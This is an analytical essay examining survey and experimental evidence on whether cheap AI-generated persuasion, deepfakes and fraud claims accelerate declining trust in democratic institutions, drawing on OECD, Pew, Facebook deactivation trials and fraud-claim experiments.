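# How cheap AI persuasion could speed up the loss of trust in democracy

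## What trust in democracy means and how AI could affect it

Trust in democracy is a loose term for the attitudes that lead people to accept elections, parliaments, governments and courts as fair. Researchers have tracked these attitudes through surveys since the late 1950s. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images or video on request, could affect them because it makes political argument and fabricated evidence, which used to take skilled labour, cheaper to produce. Someone who wants a town to believe that officials rigged the vote count can now, at little cost, set up a chatbot to argue the point with every resident who replies and make a video of ballot-stuffing that never happened.

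It is hard to tell whether AI makes trust fall faster than it otherwise would. Trust in parliaments was already falling in many democracies before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a further fall since then would prove little about AI. A pause would also prove little. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, reports in its survey *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) that the average share of people who trust their national government across 29 countries was 40.0% in 2023 and 40.7% in 2025. AI may have had no effect on trust in those two years, or it may have held back a recovery, and averages like these cannot show which happened. Evidence about each step between a cheap AI message and a citizen's loss of trust can show this, but collecting it requires first defining what the citizen stops trusting.

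### The kinds of political support

Most researchers start from the political scientist David Easton's distinction between diffuse support, which is attachment to what a political system is, and specific support, which is approval of what it does. A voter can despise the current government and still want voters to choose the next one. Easton wrote *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975) just after Watergate, the scandal that drove President Nixon from office. He asked whether Americans were moving from distrusting one president or administration to distrusting all of them. He noted that this change in attitude can be traumatic for a political system, even though the change in wording is slight.

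Surveys now measure support for democracy, support for elections and trust in election commissions separately. Support for democracy means preferring it to other forms of government. For Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies* (2026), interviewers asked people in 38 countries whether their country should choose its leaders through regular, open and honest elections or adopt other methods because elections sometimes produce bad results. According to Africa Briefing's *Africans back elections but mistrust commissions*, 74% backed elections, but only 38% trusted the commissions that run them. The wording of a question strongly affects the answers. Afrobarometer's *Democracy on shaky ground in South Africa* reports that only about half of South Africans surveyed in 2025 preferred democracy to any other kind of government, though majorities still favoured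 elections.

Satisfaction with democracy is a judgement of how well it is working. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), for example, asks Americans, "How satisfied are you with the way democracy is working in the U.S.?" People can be dissatisfied and still be committed to democracy. In an earlier Pew survey of 24 countries, a median of 77% called representative democracy a good system, while a median of 59% were dissatisfied with how democracy worked in their own country (Riccardi, *Democracy’s appeal is slipping*, Associated Press). Satisfaction can also change quickly. *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (Schulman and Wike, 2026) reports that it rose in South Korea from 28% to 61% in a single year. That rise probably reflects the election of a new president after parliament impeached the old one, rather than a doubling of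 South Koreans' attachment to democracy.

Political trust is the narrower belief that an institution will act properly without anyone watching it. The important distinction is between representative institutions (parliaments, governments and political parties) and implementing institutions (the civil service, courts and police). For both kinds, the OECD asks people how much they trust each institution on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), and counts answers of 6 and above as trust. In 2025, an average of 37% trusted their national parliament and 26% trusted political parties, compared with 54% for the courts and 63% for the police. About 45% trusted the civil service, which was closer to the level of trust in the national government than in the police.

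Trust in the two groups can also diverge quickly. In France, trust in the national government fell from 34% to 22% between 2023 and 2025, while trust in the police fell only from 67% to 65%. The OECD expects citizens to be more sceptical of institutions where political disputes take place, so it does not treat the gap between trust in parties and trust in the police as a failure of democracy. Some of that scepticism is healthy, as when citizens stop trusting a ministry because it is corrupt.

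Election confidence is the belief that officials run the vote fairly and count it accurately. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) asked Americans how confident they were that their state or local government would run a fair and accurate election that November. Pew asks a similar question about the elections as a whole, and Daniller (2026), in *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?*, reported that 55% were confident in July 2026, down from 61% two years before. Confidence changed more within each party, falling from 77% to 58% among Democrats and rising from 47% to 55% among Republicans.

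Democrats and Republicans worry about different things, even on questions where they now give nearly the same answer. Daniller found that 83% of Republicans, but only 53% of Democrats, were confident that every citizen who wanted to vote would be able to. But 79% of Democrats, against 37% of Republicans, thought the statement that ineligible voters are kept from voting described American elections well. A fake video of non-citizens voting and a fake video of police turning voters away would probably alarm different people.

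Easton expected a "reservoir of goodwill" to protect people's deeper commitments from ordinary disappointment. *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) tested that idea on a German panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. The data covered 29 rounds between 2016 and 2024, about 34,000 respondents and eight measures, ranging from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. The specific attitudes did vary more than the diffuse ones. But there was little evidence of a reservoir, because a history of satisfaction or dissatisfaction made little difference to how far a new disappointment spread from one attitude to the others.

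A rise or fall in approval of leaders tended to precede a rise or fall in belief in the political system, and the reverse was also true. The size of the later change varied a lot. When a person's satisfaction with the chancellor moved by one standard deviation (SD, the usual spread of answers in a sample), their trust in parliament moved by about 0.15 SD in the same direction at the next measurement. A one-SD change in satisfaction with democracy preceded a shift of only 0.02 SD in opposition to dictatorship.

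So a campaign that turns people against the government could do some wider harm, but people who dislike the government still seem far from wanting a dictator. This evidence comes only from Germany, which has its own reasons for rejecting dictatorship. The dictatorship question also misses differences between people, because even Germans with fairly low political support tend to pick the strongest available "no", either because they mean it or because they know it is the respectable answer. Menzner and Schweizer point out that surveys are bad at measuring people at the very bottom of the scale, who are the people one would most want to measure.

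### How to read the size of an effect

Surveys can show that trust has changed. To find out why, researchers run experiments in which a computer randomly assigns people to see a message or not. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference between them is due to the message or to chance.

In an invented example, researchers pay 2,000 people to read an article. Half read an AI-written article alleging that officials rigged an election, and the other half read one about gardening. Everyone then rates their confidence in elections from 0 to 10. The gardening group averages 6.0 and the fraud group 5.7, and the standard deviation of the answers is 2.5. The effect is a fall of 0.3 points, or 0.12 standard deviations (0.3 divided by 2.5). Researchers can compare the figure in standard deviations with results from a study that used a different scale.

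Researchers can also report the same result as the share of people who answer 6 or higher. Suppose that share is 58% in the gardening group and 53% in the fraud group. That is a fall of 5 percentage points, or about 9 percent, since 5 is roughly 9 percent of 58. Headline writers may prefer the second figure because it is larger. Chance adds uncertainty to all of these figures. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change in average score, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 0.1 points to a fall of about 0.5. With 100 in each group, it would run from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 0.4, so the experiment would not show whether trust fell or rose.

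Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment outside the laboratory by emailing the fraud article to a random half of a voter list. If one recipient in ten opens it and those readers move by the same 0.3 points, the average effect on everyone who was sent it is 0.03 points, or 0.012 SD. The 0.03 points is the effect of being assigned the article, which is what a campaign would achieve by sending it, and the 0.3 points is the effect of reading it.

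Researchers estimate the effect on people who opened the email by dividing the assigned effect by the share who opened it. Here, that is 0.03 divided by 0.1, or 0.3 points. Simply comparing people who opened the email with people who did not would be misleading, because those who open an email about election fraud probably differed to begin with. The division works only if the unopened email changed nobody's mind and the other half of the list never saw the article. Small assigned effects also take very large trials to detect. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 points, this trial would need more than 100,000 people in each group.

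Results on AI persuasion also depend on the comparison group. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, reviews early trials of AI-written political messages, measuring effects as the difference in average attitudes between groups. Messages from GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, raised American voters' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2–4%. Other trials compared AI messages with human ones and got conflicting results. GPT-4 beat political consultants and other experts in one, while Claude 3 Opus did no better than laypeople in another. Those models are long out of date, but an AI message that only matches a human one has still persuaded people, and has done so more cheaply, which is what matters here.

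Democrats' confidence in elections fell 19 points over two years of real politics, while reading the invented article once lowered confidence by 5 points. Participants answered the questions straight after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would fade within a week or whether repeated messages would add up.

### Five pathways and a test for them

Five routes from cheap AI to lower trust come up again and again:

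- Chatbots argue with citizens one at a time and talk them out of trusting an institution.
- Propagandists use AI to make false claims of election fraud more numerous or more convincing.
- Deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered recordings of things that never happened, fool people, or give politicians an excuse to call genuine recordings fake.
- Citizens come to believe that AI is manipulating other voters, and lose faith in the result whether or not it is.
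- Software posing as citizens floods public consultations, legislators' inboxes and opinion polls, until nobody can tell what the public wants.

Plausible stories about new technology are easy to write, so each of these pathways, though plausible, should meet four conditions before anyone concludes that AI is speeding up the loss of trust in that way. A pathway that falls short because the evidence contradicts it should be judged differently from one that falls short because nobody has studied it.

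1. There must be evidence that the thing AI amplifies lowers trust. Much of the persuasion research measures opinions on matters like smoking or gun control. A chatbot that changes someone's mind about guns has not made them trust parliament any less, and it may have left them feeling better informed.

2. Cost or quality must have been what held it back. A politician with ten million followers could always spread a lie about an election for nothing, so cheaper lies add little to that politician's power. They might add a lot for a small group that could never afford writers. Tailored messages are a warning here. AI made them cheap to produce, but when Summerfield and colleagues looked, none of the three trials that had tested them on people's attitudes found a significant advantage over untailored ones.

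3. It must reach people outside a laboratory. Paid participants read to the end, and voters scroll past. In the email example, that alone shrank the effect by nine-tenths, which is why a field trial with a small result can be worth more than a laboratory study with a large one.

4. No counter-effect of similar size may cancel it. The tools that produce false claims also produce rebuttals. In one trial that Summerfield and colleagues describe, three rounds of conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, and the effect could last two months. What matters for trust is the net result, and that depends on who uses the tools, and on whether the people who hear the false claim are the same people who hear the answer to it.

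## How far trust has fallen and what has moved it

The most thorough evidence on how far trust has fallen comes from Viktor Valgarðsson, Will Jennings and their colleagues, who combined 3,377 surveys of more than five million people in 143 countries, conducted between 1958 and 2019. According to the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), which summarises their results, trust in parliament fell by around 9 percentage points across democracies from 1990 to 2019, while trust in the police rose by around 13 points.

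### How the researchers measured the decline

The surveys came from 50 research projects, which worded their questions differently and offered different answer options. Valgarðsson's team classed every answer as trust or no trust. They then fitted a statistical model in which each country has a true level of trust each year and every survey measures it with some error. The model also allows for one question to give consistently higher figures than another in the same country.

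In a hypothetical country, one 2005 survey finds that 45% of people trust parliament, and another, worded differently, finds 38%. Only the second survey runs in 2006, and it finds 38% again. A simple yearly average would fall from 41.5% to 38%, although nobody has changed their mind. The team's model treats the 7-point gap as a difference in wording, so its estimate of trust stays level.

The team also tried two other methods, which also showed a fall, but the estimates differed in size. The 9-point figure comes from a regression on individual answers, which gave a fall of about 0.3 points a year. An algorithm by the political scientist James Stimson gave a fall of 18 points, from 52.5% to 34.5%. Countries with many surveys can dominate its result, so 9 points is probably the safer figure.

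Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including Argentina, Australia, Brazil, France, Italy, South Korea, Spain and the United States. It rose in only six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The fall was clearest in eastern and southern Europe, while most countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East showed no clear trend. In Latin America, trust rose until about 2014 and then fell quickly. In Britain, it fell gradually, apart from a small, apparently temporary recovery around the Brexit referendum.

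Higher trust is not always a good sign. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, trust in parliament rose only in countries that were not democracies: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and, since 2000, Russia. People there may have been afraid to tell an interviewer what they thought, or may have heard little criticism of parliament.

### The dispute over whether there is a trend

Some political scientists doubt that there has been a general decline in trust. Pippa Norris argued in 2011 that trust rises and falls without a consistent direction, a pattern she and others call "trendless fluctuations". Tom van der Meer accepts that trust fell in many older democracies in the 1960s and 1970s, but sees mostly trendless fluctuations since then.

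The disagreement comes partly from the choice of data. Norris's 2011 evidence ended by 2009, too early to capture most of what followed the financial crisis. Valgarðsson's team also argue that earlier researchers grouped different kinds of institution together. An average of trust in parliament and trust in the police shows little change, because trust in parliament fell while trust in the police rose.

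The team concede to sceptics that most individual countries in their data show no clear trend, though some have too few surveys to tell. But they point out that trust fell in far more countries than it rose in. If trust dropped by 10 points within a single electorate, they say, people would think it important even if most voters had not changed their minds.

That is a reasonable answer, and the case for an average decline is fairly strong. It is weaker for any one region, where the ranges of uncertainty at the start and end of the period often overlap. The dispute matters for AI because, if trust is not falling steadily in most countries, there is no single rate of decline that AI could speed up, and its effect has to be measured against a separate baseline for each country.

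The decline was also narrower than talk of a crisis of democracy suggests. Trust fell in the people and bodies that voters elect, but most studies of the same decades found that satisfaction with democracy fluctuated without a trend and that support for democratic principles stayed high.

### What moved trust before generative AI

The 2008 financial crisis was the clearest single shock to trust. Trust in parliament and government fell around the world afterward, and it fell sharply in Greece, Spain, Portugal and Iceland, where the crisis was severe. Norway and Switzerland came through comparatively well, and trust rose there over the longer period. This roughly fits the idea that economic failure reduces trust in government. But trust in political parties did not plunge after 2008, perhaps because it was already low after a steep fall in the 1990s.

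The crisis fits the broader explanation that people judge institutions by how they perform. Within countries, trust in parliament, government and parties moved closely together over time, with correlations of at least 0.81 (1 means they moved in lockstep, and 0 means they were unrelated). Their correlations with trust in the police were only 0.11 to 0.17. If citizens had become more cynical about everyone in authority, trust in the police should have fallen too.

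If a flood of fake AI content made people doubt everything, trust in the police and the courts should fall along with trust in parliament. If only trust in parliament fell, the cause could be bad government or AI propaganda aimed at politicians.

The effect of scandal is harder to isolate. Trust in American government began falling in the 1960s, before Watergate, and continued to fall into the 1980s, after Nixon had left office. The Vietnam War and high inflation came in the same years. Latin America's downturn in trust around 2014 is hard to attribute for a similar reason. Commodity prices fell that year, just as Brazilian investigators were uncovering bribery at the state oil company Petrobras, in a case that later implicated politicians across the region. Surveys of average trust can't separate anger about the bribes from anger about the economic slump.

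Comparing countries suggests that corruption may reduce trust. Of the six countries where trust in parliament rose, all but Ecuador regularly rank among the least corrupt in the world. But those five are also rich and have small populations, and it may be easier to govern honestly where people already trust the state, so these trends can't show how strong the effect of corruption is.

### Who governs and who wins

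An election can change confidence in days, while these other causes can all take years to work. People whose side won become more likely to believe that officials counted the votes properly. Researchers call the difference in confidence between the two sides the winner-loser gap. After Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, Connecticut Public's *Election confidence among Republicans surges after Trump's win, a new poll finds* (2024) reported that almost nine in ten voters thought the election had gone well, in stark contrast to 2020.

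Trust also depends on who already holds power. Daniller gives the share of Americans who, before each of four elections, were very or somewhat confident that the vote would be fair and accurate. The party figures include independents who lean towards a party.

| Date of survey | President | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trump | 75% | 46% | 59% |
| August 2022 | Biden | 46% | 81% | 64% |
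| July 2024 | Biden | 47% | 77% | 61% |
| July 2026 | Trump | 55% | 58% | 55% |

In the first three surveys, supporters of the president's party were far more confident than their opponents. The largest changes came between April 2020 and August 2022, when confidence fell by 29 points among Republicans and rose by 35 among Democrats. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Democrats' confidence in 2020 may have been unusually low, since 80% of them expected the pandemic to disrupt voting.

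These swings largely cancel out. Between 2020 and 2022, trust within each party moved by about 30 points, but the average for all adults rose by only 5. So changes of power can explain a decades-long decline only if some of the losers' distrust remains after their side returns to power.

This may have happened to Republicans. In July 2026, with Trump back in the White House, 55% of them were confident, 20 points lower than in April 2020. YouGov (2026) found in February that 68% of Republicans still believed Trump had received more votes than Joe Biden in 2020, a false claim that Trump has kept repeating. Republican confidence had already dropped by August 2022, so generative AI did not start the decline, though it could conceivably have slowed the recovery.

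Democrats' confidence in vote counts fell after Trump returned to office. The Associated Press' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reports a poll that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted less than a month before the November 2026 midterms. Among registered voters, 55% of Democrats had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in an accurate count, down from 75% in 2022. Over the same period, the share rose from 26% to 38% among Republicans, stayed at 34% among independents, and fell from 50% to 45% overall.

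Democrats had specific events to react to. Trump had tried to change voting rules by executive order and lawsuit, and his administration had warned California election workers that they could face prosecution if they processed ballots from noncitizens. About nine in ten Democratic voters called a president's attempts to influence elections a major problem, compared with about two in ten Republicans. About seven in ten Republican voters said the same about ineligible people voting, compared with a quarter of Democrats. These answers match what leaders of each party had been warning about, though people don't always know why they have lost trust.

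A poll with different wording gave higher figures. In the same month as the AP-NORC poll, ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans were confident that votes would be counted accurately. Those figures cover all adults rather than registered voters, and they include different answers as confidence. Overall confidence was roughly the same as in ABC News' polls before the previous two national elections, although fewer people were very confident.

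Measured trust also varies with the question asked. Loffman (2026), in *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows*, reported that two-thirds of Americans trusted their state or local government to run a fair election, down 10 points from October 2024. In YouGov's February survey, 37% thought the midterms would be fair and accurate and 22% thought they would not be, so many people had apparently not made up their minds. Only answers to the same question can show a change, so comparing the lowest of these figures with a higher one from a different question in an earlier year would not show that AI had destroyed trust.

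### After the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. In its *Survey*, the States United Democracy Center, which works with state officials to protect elections, questioned the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the vote. The share who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 47% to 54%. Among Democrats it rose from 56% to 73%, while among independents it barely changed.

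The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%. The figure for Democrats measures something different, so the two changes are not directly comparable. If a third of the people surveyed were Republicans, 5 points would be about 20 people, and some of that could be chance. The jump among Democrats is much harder to attribute to chance, and it can't have come from reaching a different group the second time, because the researchers questioned the same people twice.

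Pew's survey of 9 to 15 November was larger, with 7,692 people who said they had voted. *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reports the results by the party of the House candidate that people voted for. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) also gives the figure for Republican voters' confidence in their own vote.

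| Share who thought that | Voted Democratic | Voted Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Officials ran the elections well nationwide | 97% | 63% |
| Officials counted in-person ballots as voters intended | 97% | 76% |
| Officials counted mail and absentee ballots as voters intended | 94% | 44% |
| Officials counted their own vote accurately | 98% | 81% |

The two sides were 17 points apart in their trust in the count of their own vote and 50 points apart on mail ballots across the country. Across all parties, 94% of voters said their own community had run the election well, and 83% said the same of the whole country. People see their own polling place, but most learn about distant counts from the news, politicians and strangers online. False claims, whether or not AI wrote them, can therefore more easily influence beliefs about elections in distant places. Official reassurance may not help much.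 PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026) reports that most Americans have little or no trust in federal government information about elections.

Losing an election also doesn't always reduce trust by the same amount. Almost nine in ten voters approved of the 2024 election. Since the two sides were nearly equal in size, roughly three-quarters of the losing Democrats must have approved, even if every Republican did. In 2026, 63% of the losing Republicans approved. Statements by the losing party's leaders about the vote could explain some of the difference, since Kamala Harris conceded the day after the 2024 election.

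### What acceleration would look like

The long decline in trust began before generative AI, so AI can't have caused it, though it may have sped it up or made recovery harder. Trust in parliament was falling by about 0.3 points a year on average. If AI doubled that rate, trust after three years would be about 0.9 points lower than without AI.

If AI sped up the fall in trust by 0.3 points a year, the effect would take well over a decade to show up clearly in one country's polls, because chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points between two surveys of 1,000 people each. Combining polls from many countries reduces this problem, but recessions, scandals and elections still move trust by far more. The starting point for measuring AI's effect is also uncertain, because Valgarðsson's data end in 2019 and the pandemic came between then and the release of ChatGPT.

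If AI were lowering trust by several points a year everywhere, the OECD average would probably have dropped between 2023 and 2025, but it stayed level. Something else could have raised trust enough to offset a drop that large, but that seems unlikely across 29 countries at once.

Comparing groups exposed to different amounts of AI content would give more convincing evidence. Suppose trust had moved in parallel in two neighbouring regions for years, and then a campaign sent AI-written fraud claims to only one of them. If trust then fell further in that region, among people on the winning side as well as the losing side, the AI-written claims would be a plausible cause. Researchers would still have to rule out that the campaign chose that region because something else was going wrong there.

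Without such a comparison, the next best option is to follow one party's answers to the same question over time. After the 2022 midterms, held three weeks before ChatGPT's release, 41% of Republican voters were confident in the nationwide count of mail ballots. The share was 44% after the 2026 midterms. Republicans had won the House in 2022 and lost both chambers in 2026, so the winner-loser gap alone should have lowered the figure. Four years of increasingly capable AI had no visible effect on it, but 41% was already low, and having Trump in office may have raised confidence by as much as AI lowered it.

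The rise in overall confidence after the midterms is weaker evidence. Confidence rose even though campaigns used AI-made advertising, which counts against the idea that AI content must make confidence collapse whatever the result. But many people also got the result they wanted, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI. *In Wake of Democrats’ Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) found that 57% of Americans were excited or relieved that Democrats had won Congress. If Democrats' confidence would have risen by 20 points without AI, and AI-made content took away 3 of those points, States United would have found the 17-point rise that it did. It would have found the same rise if confidence would have risen by 17 points without AI and AI had no effect.

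## What disinformation did to trust before generative AI

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread on purpose. Governments, parties and hoaxers produced plenty of it by hand before 2022, and researchers had years to study its effects. They found little evidence that strangers' posts on social media reduced trust in elections, but stronger evidence that political leaders reduced it by telling their supporters that elections were rigged.

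### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran the best-known covert campaign. Its staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election, apparently to help Donald Trump and to deepen divisions between voters. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined who could have seen the agency's posts. It studied 1,496 Americans who shared their Twitter accounts and answered several surveys during the election campaign. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, about 1.2 billion posts, and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian.

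Scaled up to the whole country, the results suggest that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, but most of them would have seen very few. One percent of participants, or about 15 people, received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% of participants received 98%. In any week of the final month, at least half of the participants received none.

| Source of posts | Average per person per day in the final month | Share that went to the 1% who received most |
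|---|---|---|
| National news media | 106 | 24% |
| American politicians | 35 | 37% |
| Russian accounts | 4 | 70% |

The Russian posts also went mainly to people who were already persuaded. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April with their answers just before the vote. They found no meaningful link between receiving Russian posts and changes in opinion on eight issues, in how far apart the two candidates seemed, or in voting. For voting, they estimated a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

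This is good evidence that Russian tweets did not swing opinion on a large scale, but weaker evidence about trust, because the researchers did not measure confidence in elections or institutions. For nearly all the attitudes they did measure, they could rule out only links larger than 0.2 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones. The results also depend heavily on how a few committed Republicans responded, and the same tweets might have affected wavering voters differently. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have done most of its harm by convincing Americans that it had worked.

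### What surveys say about digital media and trust

Research on digital media in general looks more worrying. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles published before mid-September 2021. The large majority of its results on trust linked greater use of digital media to lower trust. Exceptions included surveys in Eastern and Central Europe that linked digital media to higher trust in democracy. Co-author Stephan Lewandowsky went further in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism*, saying that in mature democracies social media use "causes increased polarisation and decreased trust in institutions".

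The review gives that claim little support when it comes to trust in political institutions. Only 24 of the articles used methods that can show cause and effect, and few of those dealt with political trust. In an American experiment, participants whose browsers were set to open partisan news sites came to trust the mainstream media less. Other studies measured people's trust in one another. The causal studies of political trust that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe come from authoritarian regimes in Asia, where trust fell after people gained unrestricted access to the internet. It may have fallen partly because some of them learned the truth about their rulers.

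The reviewers also counted the direction of each result but not its size, because the studies differed too much to combine. A hundred tiny associations would look as alarming as a hundred large ones. "Digital media use" covers both reading a newspaper's website and reading lies on Facebook, so even a real effect on trust might not come from disinformation.

*Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* (Mansell, Durach and colleagues, 2025), a later review that drew on 1,664 sources, was more cautious and found mixed evidence. Some researchers found no direct effect of false content on polarization or voting, while others found that it made people more likely to believe stories that favoured their preferred candidate. Most of the evidence came from the United States and other Western countries, and it often covered short periods and only a few platforms.

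Scholars disagree about how much false content matters, according to a review published by the International Observatory on Information and Democracy (2025). Some think it is a minor problem because it is a small part of what people read and its effects are hard to demonstrate. Others argue that it changes what people believe and do. Both could be right if most people rarely see false content and a small minority see a great deal of it.

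### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Randomized trials can get closer to cause and effect. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the American presidential election. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the trials measured the effect of about five extra weeks away. Some people logged in anyway, but daily use was about 83% lower in the $150 group, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for the lapses.

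After the election, participants said how much they agreed with six statements, including that elections are conducted without fraud and that all adult citizens have an equal opportunity to vote. Leaving either platform made almost no difference to their answers. The 95% confidence intervals ruled out an effect of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction, a much more precise result than the one on Russian tweets. There was also no significant effect on the fraud statement alone, either then or in a follow-up survey in December.

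Facebook seemed to spread some false beliefs. People who stayed off it were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast in 2020. Their overall improvement in telling true stories from false ones was small, however, and did not meet the researchers' own standard of significance. They also knew less about real news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar loss of news knowledge in a trial during France's 2022 presidential election.

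So using Facebook may have led some people to believe a lie about ballots without lowering average confidence in the election. Perhaps those people already had little confidence in it, or perhaps other things they saw on Facebook reassured them.

The one exception was that access to Facebook reduced the perceived legitimacy of the election among people who used it more than the median participant. The researchers compared many subgroups, and a few differences will usually turn up by chance, so the result needs to be replicated. But it fits the idea that any harm falls mostly on a minority of heavy users.

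Changing what people see, without removing the platform, had no measurable effect on attitudes either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users during the same election. The eight attitude measures that showed no measurable change included belief in false claims, but trust in institutions is not among the measures the researchers highlight.

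Both experiments tested what happens when individual users' feeds change while everyone else's stay the same. Someone who leaves Facebook still hears from friends who use it and from politicians who campaign on it. If Facebook lowers trust by changing how politicians behave, it would do so among both those who left and those who stayed, and the trial would find no difference. The deactivation trials also could not measure the effect of anything people shared after election day, including the "Stop the Steal" posts that disputed Trump's defeat, because participants got their accounts back the day after the vote.

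The participants were also unusual. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, but fewer than 20,000 ended up in the main sample. Meta paid for the research and employed some of the authors, though the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

### Why surveys find more harm than experiments

Much of the gap between the surveys and the trials probably comes from who chooses to read what. Suppose that half of 1,000 people trust parliament and half do not. A website that attacks politicians attracts 60% of the distrustful people and 30% of the trusting ones, but changes nobody's mind. Of its 450 readers, 150 (33%) trust parliament, compared with 350 (64%) of the 550 non-readers. A survey would find trust about 30 points lower among readers than among non-readers.

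Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same people over time, as Eady and colleagues did, because a person's fixed traits then cancel out. They can't remove it completely, because circumstances can change too. For example, someone who loses a job may start spending more time online and lose trust in the government in the same month.

Surveys also often rely on people's own estimates of how much time they spend online. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Americans to judge true and false claims from recent news, once during the 2020 election and again during the pandemic. They also tracked what many of the participants did on their devices. People who reported using YouTube more were slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, but this link was not significant in the tracking data. More use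 of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in this ability by either measure.

Selective publication may widen the gap. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found relatively few results showing no effect, which could mean that digital media usually has an effect or that researchers tend not to publish when they find none. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 results compared in the review.

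The surveys still have some value, because a trial that takes people off Facebook for five weeks can't measure the effect of using it for ten years, and a slow effect on a whole society might appear only in observational data. The trials rule out a large, quick effect on the average user, at least among people willing to take part, but a small effect that builds up over years is still possible.

The effect of a false story on trust may also depend on whom it favours. Katherine Ognyanova and colleagues, in *Misinformation in action* (2020), combined surveys from before and after the 2018 American midterms with records of participants' web browsing. Exposure to fake news was associated with lower trust in the mainstream media across party lines, but with higher trust in political institutions among moderates and conservatives. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the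 time, and most of the fake news that these participants read leaned right, so it may have made the government look better. These associations can't show that fake news caused either difference, but they suggest that researchers who measure only trust in government could miss some kinds of harm, because a government that lies successfully may become more trusted.

### False claims of fraud by political leaders

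Experiments on fraud claims by politicians found a clearer effect. For *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021), Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues ran an online experiment with more than 4,000 Americans after the 2018 midterms. Prominent Republicans had alleged fraud in those elections without good evidence. Some participants read tweets making such allegations, others read similar tweets followed by fact-checks, and a comparison group read tweets about unrelated subjects.

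Reading the allegations lowered confidence in elections by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on average. Republicans and people who approved of Trump accounted for most of the fall. Fact-checks from mainstream sources did not measurably restore confidence. The experiment did not establish why, but many of the people whose confidence fell may also have distrusted the fact-checkers. Warning people before they see a false claim might work better than correcting it afterwards.

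Support for democracy itself did not measurably fall. That fits the German evidence that people can turn against a government without wanting a dictator.

For *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms* (2021), Katherine Clayton and colleagues surveyed the same Americans several times in the weeks before the 2020 election. They randomly assigned some of them to read a series of Trump's tweets attacking the legitimacy of the vote. Among people who approved of Trump's performance as president, the tweets reduced trust in elections and increased the belief that the election was rigged. The tweets had no measurable effect on support for political violence or on belief in democracy. Clayton's team did not test fact-checks, so the evidence that corrections failed comes from Berlinski's experiment.

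Both experiments probably overstate the effect a few tweets would have on an ordinary day, when many people would scroll past them. But they may understate the effect of the whole campaign of fraud claims, because many participants had already heard similar claims for years and a few more tweets could add only a little.

Events outside the laboratory are consistent with a large effect. In the surveys for the deactivation trials, the perceived legitimacy of the election dropped substantially among Republicans and rose substantially among Democrats between 4 and 16 November 2020, while Trump was losing the count and calling it fraudulent. Some of the change was surely the usual gap between winners and losers, and we can't tell from these figures how much Trump's claims added. Mansell and colleagues still list the effect of politicians' lies among unsettled research questions.

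### Why the messenger matters

The experiments with politicians' tweets found an effect at least twice as large as the largest average effect consistent with the Facebook trials. The two results aren't directly comparable, because reading several tweets about fraud in a survey is very different from scrolling past them among other posts in a feed. But there are good reasons to expect a leader's claim to do more damage than a stranger's.

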